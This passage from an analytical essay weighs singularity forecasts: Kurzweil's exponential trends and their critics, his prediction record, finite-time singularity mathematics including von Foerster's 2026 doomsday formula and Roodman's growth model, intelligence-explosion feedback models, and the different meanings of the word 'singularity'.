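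So a point on an exponential can be important if something outside the curve makes it so. A reader of Kelly's newsletter makes a similar objection to the claim that no point on the curve is special, comparing the Singularity to a phase transition, where the rules change abruptly although the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Nobody could predict from a graph of water temperature rising from 20°C to 90°C that the water will boil at 100°C.

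This defence works quite well for 2029, because human ability provides the threshold. It is much weaker for 2045, unless Kurzweil can say what changes when machine intelligence reaches a billion times our own.

### How long can the S-curves continue?

Theodore Modis, a physicist, helped to supply Kurzweil's evidence. He combined several lists of great events in history into 28 milestones, which appear on one of the graphs in the 2005 book. But Modis thinks that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long, and that growth in technology will turn out to be an S-curve. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

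k(1 − x/L)

where x is the present size of the quantity, L is its ceiling and k is the rate at which it started. When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, which nobody would notice in real data. Yet the quantity can now increase only a hundredfold. Modis says that this is roughly how much growth remains at what Kurzweil calls the knee.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects on physical grounds. Computing requires matter, and nobody can collect matter faster than the speed of light. So the amount within reach can grow no faster than the volume of a sphere expanding at that speed, which increases with the cube of time. Between year 100 and year 200, the sphere's volume grows eightfold, while a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about a million trillion trillion. Exponential growth in computing must therefore eventually stop, unless physicists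 discover something new.

Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling. According to his models, computing will approach the physical limits within a couple of centuries, but not during this one. Szabo's argument therefore doesn't rule out either of Kurzweil's dates. Modis's argument is a more serious challenge, because growth can stop for many reasons long before it reaches the physical limits.

Critics cite Australia's rabbits, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolving technology doesn't use up a resource of that kind, because each generation of tools helps people make better ones. Individual technologies do reach their limits, which he regards as part of his theory. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project, reports that Gordon Moore said in 2005 that his trend would not last forever.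 Kurzweil had already predicted when it would end.

Kurzweil's argument needs successive S-curves to add up to exponential growth, which depends on how soon each new technology arrives and how much it raises the ceiling. Suppose each technology has a ceiling a thousand times as high as the last, and a new one takes over every ten years. The series then doubles about once a year. If engineers instead need ten years to find the first replacement, twenty to find the second and forty to find the third, the S-curves still follow one another, but the overall rate of doubling keeps falling. If replacements arrive every ten years but each raises the ceiling by a fixed amount instead of a fixed multiple, growth is roughly linear.

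Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential therefore depends on how often the replacements come and how good they are. Kurzweil can point to four replacements in computing, each of which came in time. That is decent evidence that a fifth would also come, but four cases are a very small sample from which to derive a law.

### Did Kurzweil choose the curves that go up?

Critics have also accused Kurzweil of choosing data that suit him. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his answer to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he asks whether Lanier really thinks some calculating device of 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001. He adds that plotting more devices only makes the succession of S-curves clearer. This defence of the computing graph is convincing, because a different choice of machines might have changed the doubling times a little but couldn't have made the trend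 disappear.

Another objection is that Kurzweil chose which technologies to plot. The examples in his 2001 essay include computer memory, DNA sequencing, internet hosts and wireless communication, all of which were improving rapidly. Someone who extrapolated crewed spaceflight from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases by the end of the century. Naam's example of drug development, where progress has slowed exponentially, is an even bigger problem for his argument.

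Kurzweil says his law applies to "all of technology", but that people can measure it precisely in information technologies. His evidence fits the law much better if it covers only information technologies. If it covers all technology, he has to explain why some important technologies have stalled. He can't answer that they have yet to become information technologies, because then no technology could ever count against the law.

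The choice of events matters most in Kurzweil's longest timeline, the "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each major event, he plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after life began, and the web came fourteen years after the personal computer. When both axes are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies by ten, the points fall close to a straight line.

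Such a line is easy to produce. If we choose one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on, the gaps between them are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million, and the points lie exactly on a straight line, whatever the events were. (The gaps shrink towards zero at a fixed date, so the pattern is actually hyperbolic growth.) People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones and tend to think them more important. A scholar in 1500 listing the great events of history would probably have put many of them in the previous few centuries, and might have concluded that the countdown was nearly over.

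Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked the events himself. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This shows that the trend doesn't come from his personal taste, but modern authors compiled all the lists, and averaging them can't remove a bias they share. We don't need the graph to see that technology has sped up since the Stone Age. The graph is supposed to add a regular rate of acceleration that we can project forwards, and that regularity is the part most likely to come from the choice of events.

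### How good is his record?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the years 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for other people to check his predictions. He scored the 2009 predictions himself before others did, judging 89 of the 108 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports these figures and adds that scoring him is "difficult and contentious".

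Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then working on AI forecasting, got very different results. He first checked ten predictions chosen at random and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he noted that Kurzweil, when marking his own predictions, had interpreted nearly every ambiguous phrase in his own favour. Armstrong then split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum Less Wrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, according to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false.

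*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of the ratings of Kurzweil's predictions were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a site that rewarded volunteers with points, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

The results for 2019 were worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong asked assessors to judge only whether each statement was true, however trivial. Thirty-four people assessed some or all of 105 statements. About a quarter of their ratings were true or weakly true, and about two-thirds were false or weakly false. Predictions about virtual reality did particularly badly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes one, that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available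 and fully convincing by then. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu gives Kurzweil an overall accuracy of 7%.

Scores ranging from 94% down to 7% clearly depend on the scorers as well as on Kurzweil. How they divide the text into predictions matters a lot. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his assessors marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for predicting that local roads would change little. Splitting can also lower his score, since one wrong assumption may lead to several wrong statements.

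It is also hard to say what a good score would be. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific, such as that most personal computers would have no moving parts. But when a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression. Nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to predict the same things, so we can't tell whether Kurzweil knew more than they did.

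The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong are more informative than the number. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. His prediction that carbon nanotube chips would replace silicon was completely wrong. But he foresaw usable speech recognition, translation in ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks when few people would have predicted them from the methods then available. This is some reason to take his prediction for 2029 more seriously than his predictions about robots in the bloodstream, though it doesn't establish that he will be right about 2029.

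### Forecasting a quantity and forecasting its effects

Kurzweil often moves from a quantity that people can measure to a claim about society that they can't. He says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, which makes 20,460 altogether. But to check the claim, someone would have to decide how many years of progress an invention like the smartphone represents, whereas calculations per second can be measured directly.

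Felten thinks the benefits of computing grow much more slowly than computing itself. By his estimate, computers improved about ten-billionfold over half a century without fundamentally changing human existence. His example from within AI is chess, where computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in a straight line.

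Felten's chess example is less damaging than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but the odds are just as natural a measure, and by that measure the same programs improved exponentially. Nobody has agreed on a unit for intelligence in general, so it is hard to say whether it is growing exponentially or linearly.

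Steady growth in Elo ratings was enough for computers to overtake people. Kurzweil recalls that Kasparov was scornful of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. A forecaster could have estimated that date fairly well by extending the straight line of computer ratings to Kasparov's, without any law of accelerating returns, but could not have used the same graph to predict whether people would keep playing chess afterwards.

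The human genome is Kurzweil's best example of a successful forecast. In 1990, he says, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so sceptics thought the whole job would take a century or more. But if annual output doubles each year, the job is finished during the fourteenth year. The project had allowed fifteen years and finished slightly early. Kurzweil was right to reason exponentially, because he was forecasting how fast laboratories could read DNA.

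Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to drug development at a 2003 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure. James Watson, one of the discoverers, predicted that by 2053 drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a single gene, and that drugs for humans would be available in five to ten years. No such drug had appeared by 2013. Doctors now prescribe effective weight-loss drugs to millions of people, but these work mainly by making patients want to eat less.

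## Can growth run to infinity on a calculable date?

Kurzweil had to choose 2045 himself, because an exponential trend has no special date. Hyperbolic growth has one because its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doublings take ten years, five years, two and a half years and so on, infinitely many of them fit within 20 years.

It takes surprisingly little to produce such a date. Let x be the quantity, and suppose it grows according to

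dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

where a is a positive constant. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, a·x^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is always a, and x grows exponentially. If ε is above zero, the growth rate rises as x gets bigger.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow x^(−ε), which shrinks as x grows. Its rate of change is −ε·x^(−ε−1)·dx/dt, and substituting the equation for dx/dt leaves −εa, a constant. So x^(−ε) falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line must hit zero on some date. If we call that date T, then x^(−ε) = εa(T − t), and therefore

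x = (εa(T − t))^(−1/ε)

which is infinite at T. This date is the finite-time singularity.

Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. The example of ten years, five years and so on has ε = 1. With ε = 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and if the first takes ten years, the whole infinite series takes about 149. With ε = 0.01, it takes nearly 1,450 years. Any ε above zero gives a date, even when growth is very close to exponential, which makes the date hard to trust. With ε = 0.01, the first ten doublings take about 97 years, whereas exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, takes 100 with the same first doubling. Someone with a century of ordinary data could hardly tell the two apart.

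### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns world population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in Science.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, because its members compete for food. This works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A population that talks can act together against nature, so more people may bring better techniques, better living conditions and faster growth. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, as in the equation above, and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ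 to 1958. They got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This corresponds to an ε of about 1.01, so the population doubles in roughly half the time remaining. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* suggests he chose it for that reason. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to control population growth, which they thought would mean cutting the birth rate by about half.

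They were more serious about how well the formula fitted the past. They calculated that, with the population data of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. But when they ran the formula backwards to find the date of the first human, it gave about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the formula assumes people who can communicate, so it doesn't apply to the distant past.

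The formula did quite well for the first few decades after they published it:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For a long time, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website lists the follow-ups that Science printed, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

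The formula's failure showed in the growth rate well before it showed in the population totals. The formula requires an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the predicted date, which is about 1.7% for 1968, 2.5% for 1987 and 14% for 2020. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Growth therefore dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was by then far enough above the formula's prediction to stay above it for another twenty years.

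The formula relied on a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. In the twentieth century the last step failed, as people who became richer began to have fewer children. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) calls that year the one in which the singularity was cancelled. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, instead blames the formula's lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would eventually have stopped the growth, but it doesn't explain the slowdown, because food per person was rising while population growth slowed.

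The blog post also shows that the data only loosely constrain the date. Readers can move doomsday to 2100, raise the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, and still get a reasonable fit.

### Twelve thousand years of output

If people spend their extra wealth on research instead of children, economic output might keep accelerating even though population does not. David Roodman tested this idea for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His data begin in 10,000 BCE with an estimated 4 million people, each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, for a gross world product of $1.6 billion. By 2019, gross world product had reached $73.6 trillion in the same dollars.

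Roodman first drew a curve like von Foerster's through these figures. It fitted remarkably well and reached infinity in 2047. But history has included plagues, wars and depressions, and he hoped that a model that allowed for such accidents would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. He built one in which random shocks disturb the economy and affect everything afterwards, and ran it thousands of times to produce alternative histories. The economy exploded by 3000 BCE in one simulated history, but in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

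With the shocks included, the model still went to infinity. Starting from the actual output of 2019, its median date for the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that the economy would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, because Roodman accounted for uncertainty in his parameter estimates but not for the possibility that he had chosen the wrong kind of model.

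Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating the years up to that date, and seeing where the real figure fell among the results. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. The model therefore underestimates output during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in recent decades. Its fitted curve implies growth of around 8% a year by 2026, but the world economy has been growing at about 3%. The early sign of trouble with von Foerster's formula was also that actual growth fell behind it.

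Roodman's evidence is also less independent of von Foerster's than it looks. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so historians estimate early output largely from population. For most of the twelve thousand years he covers, Roodman's output figures therefore mainly reflect population growth.

He also offers a theoretical argument for the curve. Economists usually treat output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. After another generation,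 output is 42 × 42 = 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

The economist Robert Solow avoided this explosion in his influential 1950s model by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate however rich a society becomes. That assumption matches the last century or so in industrial countries, but it leaves out the money they spend on research.

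Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to explain both the acceleration of growth over ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years. Higher output used to increase the number of people as well as capital and technology, but it stopped increasing the population once birth rates fell. In a shorter piece, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that new ideas probably become harder to find. If they do, the number of researchers has to keep growing exponentially just to keep income growing at a constant rate. So it isn't surprising that growth has not accelerated since 1880, but it could accelerate if higher output again increased the number of minds.

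*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) presents an earlier model, in which people's impatience to spend limits investment at first. Later, only the world's total wealth limits it, and growth becomes much faster. Like Roodman, Hanson extrapolated from the economy's growth since 10,000 BCE, but because he chose a different equation, he estimated that the explosion would come around 2150, a century later than Roodman's date.

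### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what the American economy would look like if a singularity were approaching, then checked whether it looked like that.

He starts with computers that can replace people in more and more kinds of work. People are scarce, but investors can keep adding computers. If computers are good enough substitutes, the owners of capital receive a growing share of national income, labour becomes less of a constraint, and growth speeds up. In a draft of the article, he defined the Singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, an extraordinary but finite rate. In his numerical example, growth began to accelerate once capital received more than 80% of income.

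A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests:

- Productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing down.
- Wage growth should also be speeding up, and it was slowing down too.
- Capital goods should be getting very cheap, but outside computing their prices were falling slowly.
- The stock of capital should be growing relative to output, but it was shrinking slightly.
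- Capital's share of income should be rising, and it was, but so slowly that it would take about a century to approach 100%.
- Information technology should be a growing part of all capital, and it was, but it would need more than a century to dominate.

The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints the introduction to Nordhaus's article, which gives as a "tentative conclusion" that the Singularity is not near. Nordhaus was aware of the trend that impressed Kurzweil, and put the fall in the cost of computing since 1940 at 53% a year. But he argued that a product affects the whole economy in proportion to what people spend on it. If computing accounts for 2% of spending and grows by 50% a year, it adds one percentage point to overall growth. It can add much more only if its share of spending rises, which requires the amount of computing people buy to grow faster than its price falls.

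This explains well why a century of cheaper computing has not already transformed growth. The estimates of a hundred years or more are less convincing. Nordhaus got them by assuming that slow trends would continue at their existing pace, although the tests are supposed to detect acceleration. One participant in the forum discussion also thought his method relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data. The same person thought Roodman's date should be at least 20 to 40 years later, because periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's model doesn't account for.

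Nordhaus's approach has the advantage that other economists can repeat the tests every few years and see whether the answers change. But they might not get much warning, because AI companies could greatly speed up their own research while they were still a small part of the American economy, and none of the six measures would move much until the companies' products spread.

### When AI does the research

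AI could restore the link that broke in the twentieth century. A company that wants more human researchers has to wait for people to grow up and study, but once software can do research, the company can buy computers and run more copies. Alexander describes this as converting money into researchers.

Whether progress would then accelerate depends on whether research output grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving AI and take 12 months to double their research output. They can then do twice as much work a month. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the infinite series of doublings ends after 48 months. If each needs three times as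 much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI is improving itself.

In all three cases new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last one. The threshold is lower when people still do part of the research. If the AI and human parts are equally important, doubling the AI's output multiplies total research by √2, or about 1.41. Progress then slows in the middle case, where each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. AI would have to take over about 58% of the research, by this measure, before progress in that case began to accelerate. A small increase in automation could matter a lot near the threshold and very little elsewhere.

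Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself. In a software explosion, AI systems improve algorithms and training methods but use existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion they also design better chips, and in a full-stack explosion they also run the factories that make them. Automating more of the work strengthens the feedback but slows each round. Engineers can put a better algorithm to use within weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. A software explosion would therefore probably be the fastest to start, and might be the first to run out of improvements.

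*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these loops in one economic model. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. Those six years start only once software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't give a calendar date.

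Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting such growth. One is that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly good evidence. Chalmers, for example, argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can greatly improve the result. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only modestly more able than an average person, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing much. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers showed at most that one round of improvement was fast, and an intelligence explosion needs many rounds.

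Thorstad's next reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught first. His example from computing is Moore's law, which engineers sustained from 1971 to 2014 even though their research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

That example is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it sounds. If chips doubled every two years, they went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed on average only about 14% more research than the one before. In the race described above, growth would be explosive at that rate, since the threshold is 100% more. Chip research never exploded, because doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of engineers. We can't tell from the falling productivity alone what would happen if it did.

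Thorstad's objection about performance is more relevant. Felten described linear gains in chess from exponentially more computing, and Thorstad cites research that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He also observes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can answer that doubling computing power also lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, even if none of them becomes cleverer. But this works only as long as twice as many researchers get nearly twice as much done, and experience with large projects gives reason to doubt that.

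His remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Experiments, factories and power stations are obvious candidates for the last tenth. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. That is true, but the speed of automation is also in dispute.

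Physical limits rule out infinity but leave room for an enormous change. In the 48-month example, AI output would have grown a thousandfold after about 45 months, and growth could stop there with little difference to the people living through it. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent critics, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad is probably right that nobody has shown hyperbolic growth to be likely, but his objections bear less on whether a shorter burst of fast progress is likely.

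The next question is whether the feedback in today's AI research is already strong enough. In July 2026 Tom Cunningham and eight other economists published a paper of simple models on how AI might speed up AI research. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them explain that people have defined "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. (METR assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems.) According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Self-Sustaining Acceleration*, the July paper distinguishes mere feedback from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps up or increases its pace purely because its results feed back into further progress.

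By that standard, rapid progress in AI alone doesn't show that the feedback has passed the threshold. AI companies have bought more chips and spent more on research as their systems have become more helpful, and any of these could speed up progress. To isolate the feedback, economists would need to estimate how fast AI would improve if the money, chips and human researchers stayed the same. Laboratories' own figures for how much research their systems lead don't measure this, because a system could lead most of the work while each new improvement took longer than the last.

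### What the date tells us

Nobody who has calculated a finite-time singularity expects anything real to become infinite. Roodman points out that his equations treat innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world at once. Real inventions take time to spread. Continuing his example of the four inputs one generation at a time produces gigantic but finite numbers.

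T is therefore the latest date on which the equation could still be true, provided that its constants are right. The equation may fail well before then, as von Foerster's did by about fifty years. Growth in such a model is also concentrated just before T. In one of Bostrom's models of an intelligence explosion, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in the first seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. An interruption two months before the end would prevent most of that growth.

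Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who think that a singularity in a model foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime". This may be a good reason to expect something unusual, but we can't infer from it what will happen. When Roodman added natural resources to one of his models, the economy took off as before, used up the resources and collapsed. Up to the take-off, a graph of that economy would have looked much like a graph of one that went on to become extremely rich.

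Von Foerster's formula had only one variable, the number of people, so he could not have used it to predict that families would shrink. Someone who trusted Roodman's equation completely could be confident that it would stop working by about 2063, the end of his 95% range, but they still wouldn't know whether people would be alive in 2064, or how rich they would be.

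## Is the disagreement about a word or about the future?

Roodman's equation, Kurzweil's price curves and Vinge's opaque wall all go by the name of the Singularity, although they have little else in common. Anders Sandberg, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, later went through the literature to see what people meant by the word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings:

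- Kurzweil and John Smart mean exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economic and social change that comes with it.
- Some writers mean only that better technology helps people develop the next technology sooner.
- Good and Yudkowsky mean that smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter still, in a strong feedback loop.
- The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant the creation of a superintelligence.
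- Vinge means that rapid change or superhuman minds will make the future impossible to predict.
- The systems theorist Valentin Turchin and others mean a shift to a new form of organisation, like the one in which single cells first joined to form larger bodies.
- Sornette means a crisis. Growing complexity brings bigger payoffs but also more instability, until the system has to start working differently.
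- Modis and the Extropians mean the inflexion point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- Hardly anybody means that progress will become infinite on some date, though critics often dismiss the whole idea as if everybody did.

Some of these meanings are opposites. If Modis announced that the Singularity had arrived, he would mean that progress was about to slow down, but Kurzweil's readers would think he meant it was about to speed up.

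Sandberg thinks that several of the things on his list would probably happen together, which helps to explain why writers mix them up. But one can happen without the others. In one of his models, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. If people are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, the machines draw level after 18 years and then go ahead, so a superintelligence eventually appears although nothing has accelerated. It might still come as a shock, because Sandberg suggests that people are bad at telling apart degrees of less-than-human intelligence. The machines would seem to make no progress for years and then to improve suddenly.

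People who agree on a meaning may still have different events in mind. The change could happen to one machine or to the whole economy, and on the timescale of computers or of history. Sandberg mentions that this confusion has led some critics to say people should avoid the term altogether.

### Where the schools contradict one another

Sandberg sorts most uses of "Singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These groups match the three schools that Yudkowsky described in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the schools conflicted in their strong claims.

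Bold believers in accelerating change think that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. Bold believers in an event horizon think that only an equally clever mind could know what a superhuman one will do. Bold believers in an intelligence explosion expect a chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and not necessarily along a smooth curve.

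Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Someone who believes in the horizon must object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind greater than his own, while a believer in the explosion must object that the curve is far too slow, because the engineers will no longer be human. Yudkowsky found it very annoying when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

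His contradictions all concern the time after the first smarter-than-human mind. Before then, progress can follow smooth curves up to a horizon past which prediction fails, and in 1993 Vinge used such curves to estimate when the horizon would arrive. So "predictable" and "unpredictable" contradict each other only if they describe the same years, and people who argue about whether the future is known often don't say which years they mean.

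### Banning the word

Some arguments seem to be about the world but are about language. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) introduces them with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he moves.

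Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. Many disputes are only partly verbal. To test a dispute, he suggests banning the expression and looking for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about and that bears on their original dispute. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can argue about it more clearly. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find they have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

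Yudkowsky had proposed much the same test in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). One man says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and another says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", the first man says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the second says that nobody hears it, and both statements can be true.

Chalmers and Yudkowsky both suggest banning a disputed word, but they differ on what to do next. Chalmers is willing to replace it with two new terms, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and ask whether people still disagree about either. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word at all and tells people to describe what they expect to observe. His advice is safer for "the Singularity" because the existing substitutes have already changed meaning. "Event horizon" was supposed to mean a limit on prediction, but Fortune (2025) explained it as the point at which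 AI begins to improve itself.

The test can also expose a false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say they expected artificial intelligence within thirty years, and would congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might find they expected very different things. He added, "Likewise that other term", probably a dig at the Singularity, since he was talking about futurists.

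Chalmers also points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another, depending on what else they agree about. So whether a dispute over "the Singularity has begun" is only about words depends on who is saying it and who is objecting.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He never defines "singularity", and he uses it in all three of its main senses. He describes "the long arc of exponential technological progress", which is accelerating change. He finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, which suggests a prediction horizon. And he calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is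 the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

Altman's claim that we are past the event horizon fits poorly with two other things he writes. He says that progress looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". That describes an exponential, which has no special point that could serve as a horizon. He also predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. This forecast is sensible, but it is odd to make it after saying that we have passed the event horizon.

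In the first week of January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said on the Moonshots podcast, "We're in the singularity." LaPresse (2026) reported that he explained it there as a point of no return, similar to an event horizon. At the end of the month, people were sharing conversations from Moltbook, a new social network on which AI agents post messages to each other. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that Musk called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity". This describes a longer process, since a point of no return cannot have early stages. Musk added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. He was right, since the fraction is about one part in twenty trillion, but on that scale the transformation has barely started.

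Musk's past predictions give some reason for caution. Electrek (2026) quotes him saying "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and reports that in 2024 he expected that by 2025 there would be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. When 2025 ended without it, he moved the date to 2026.

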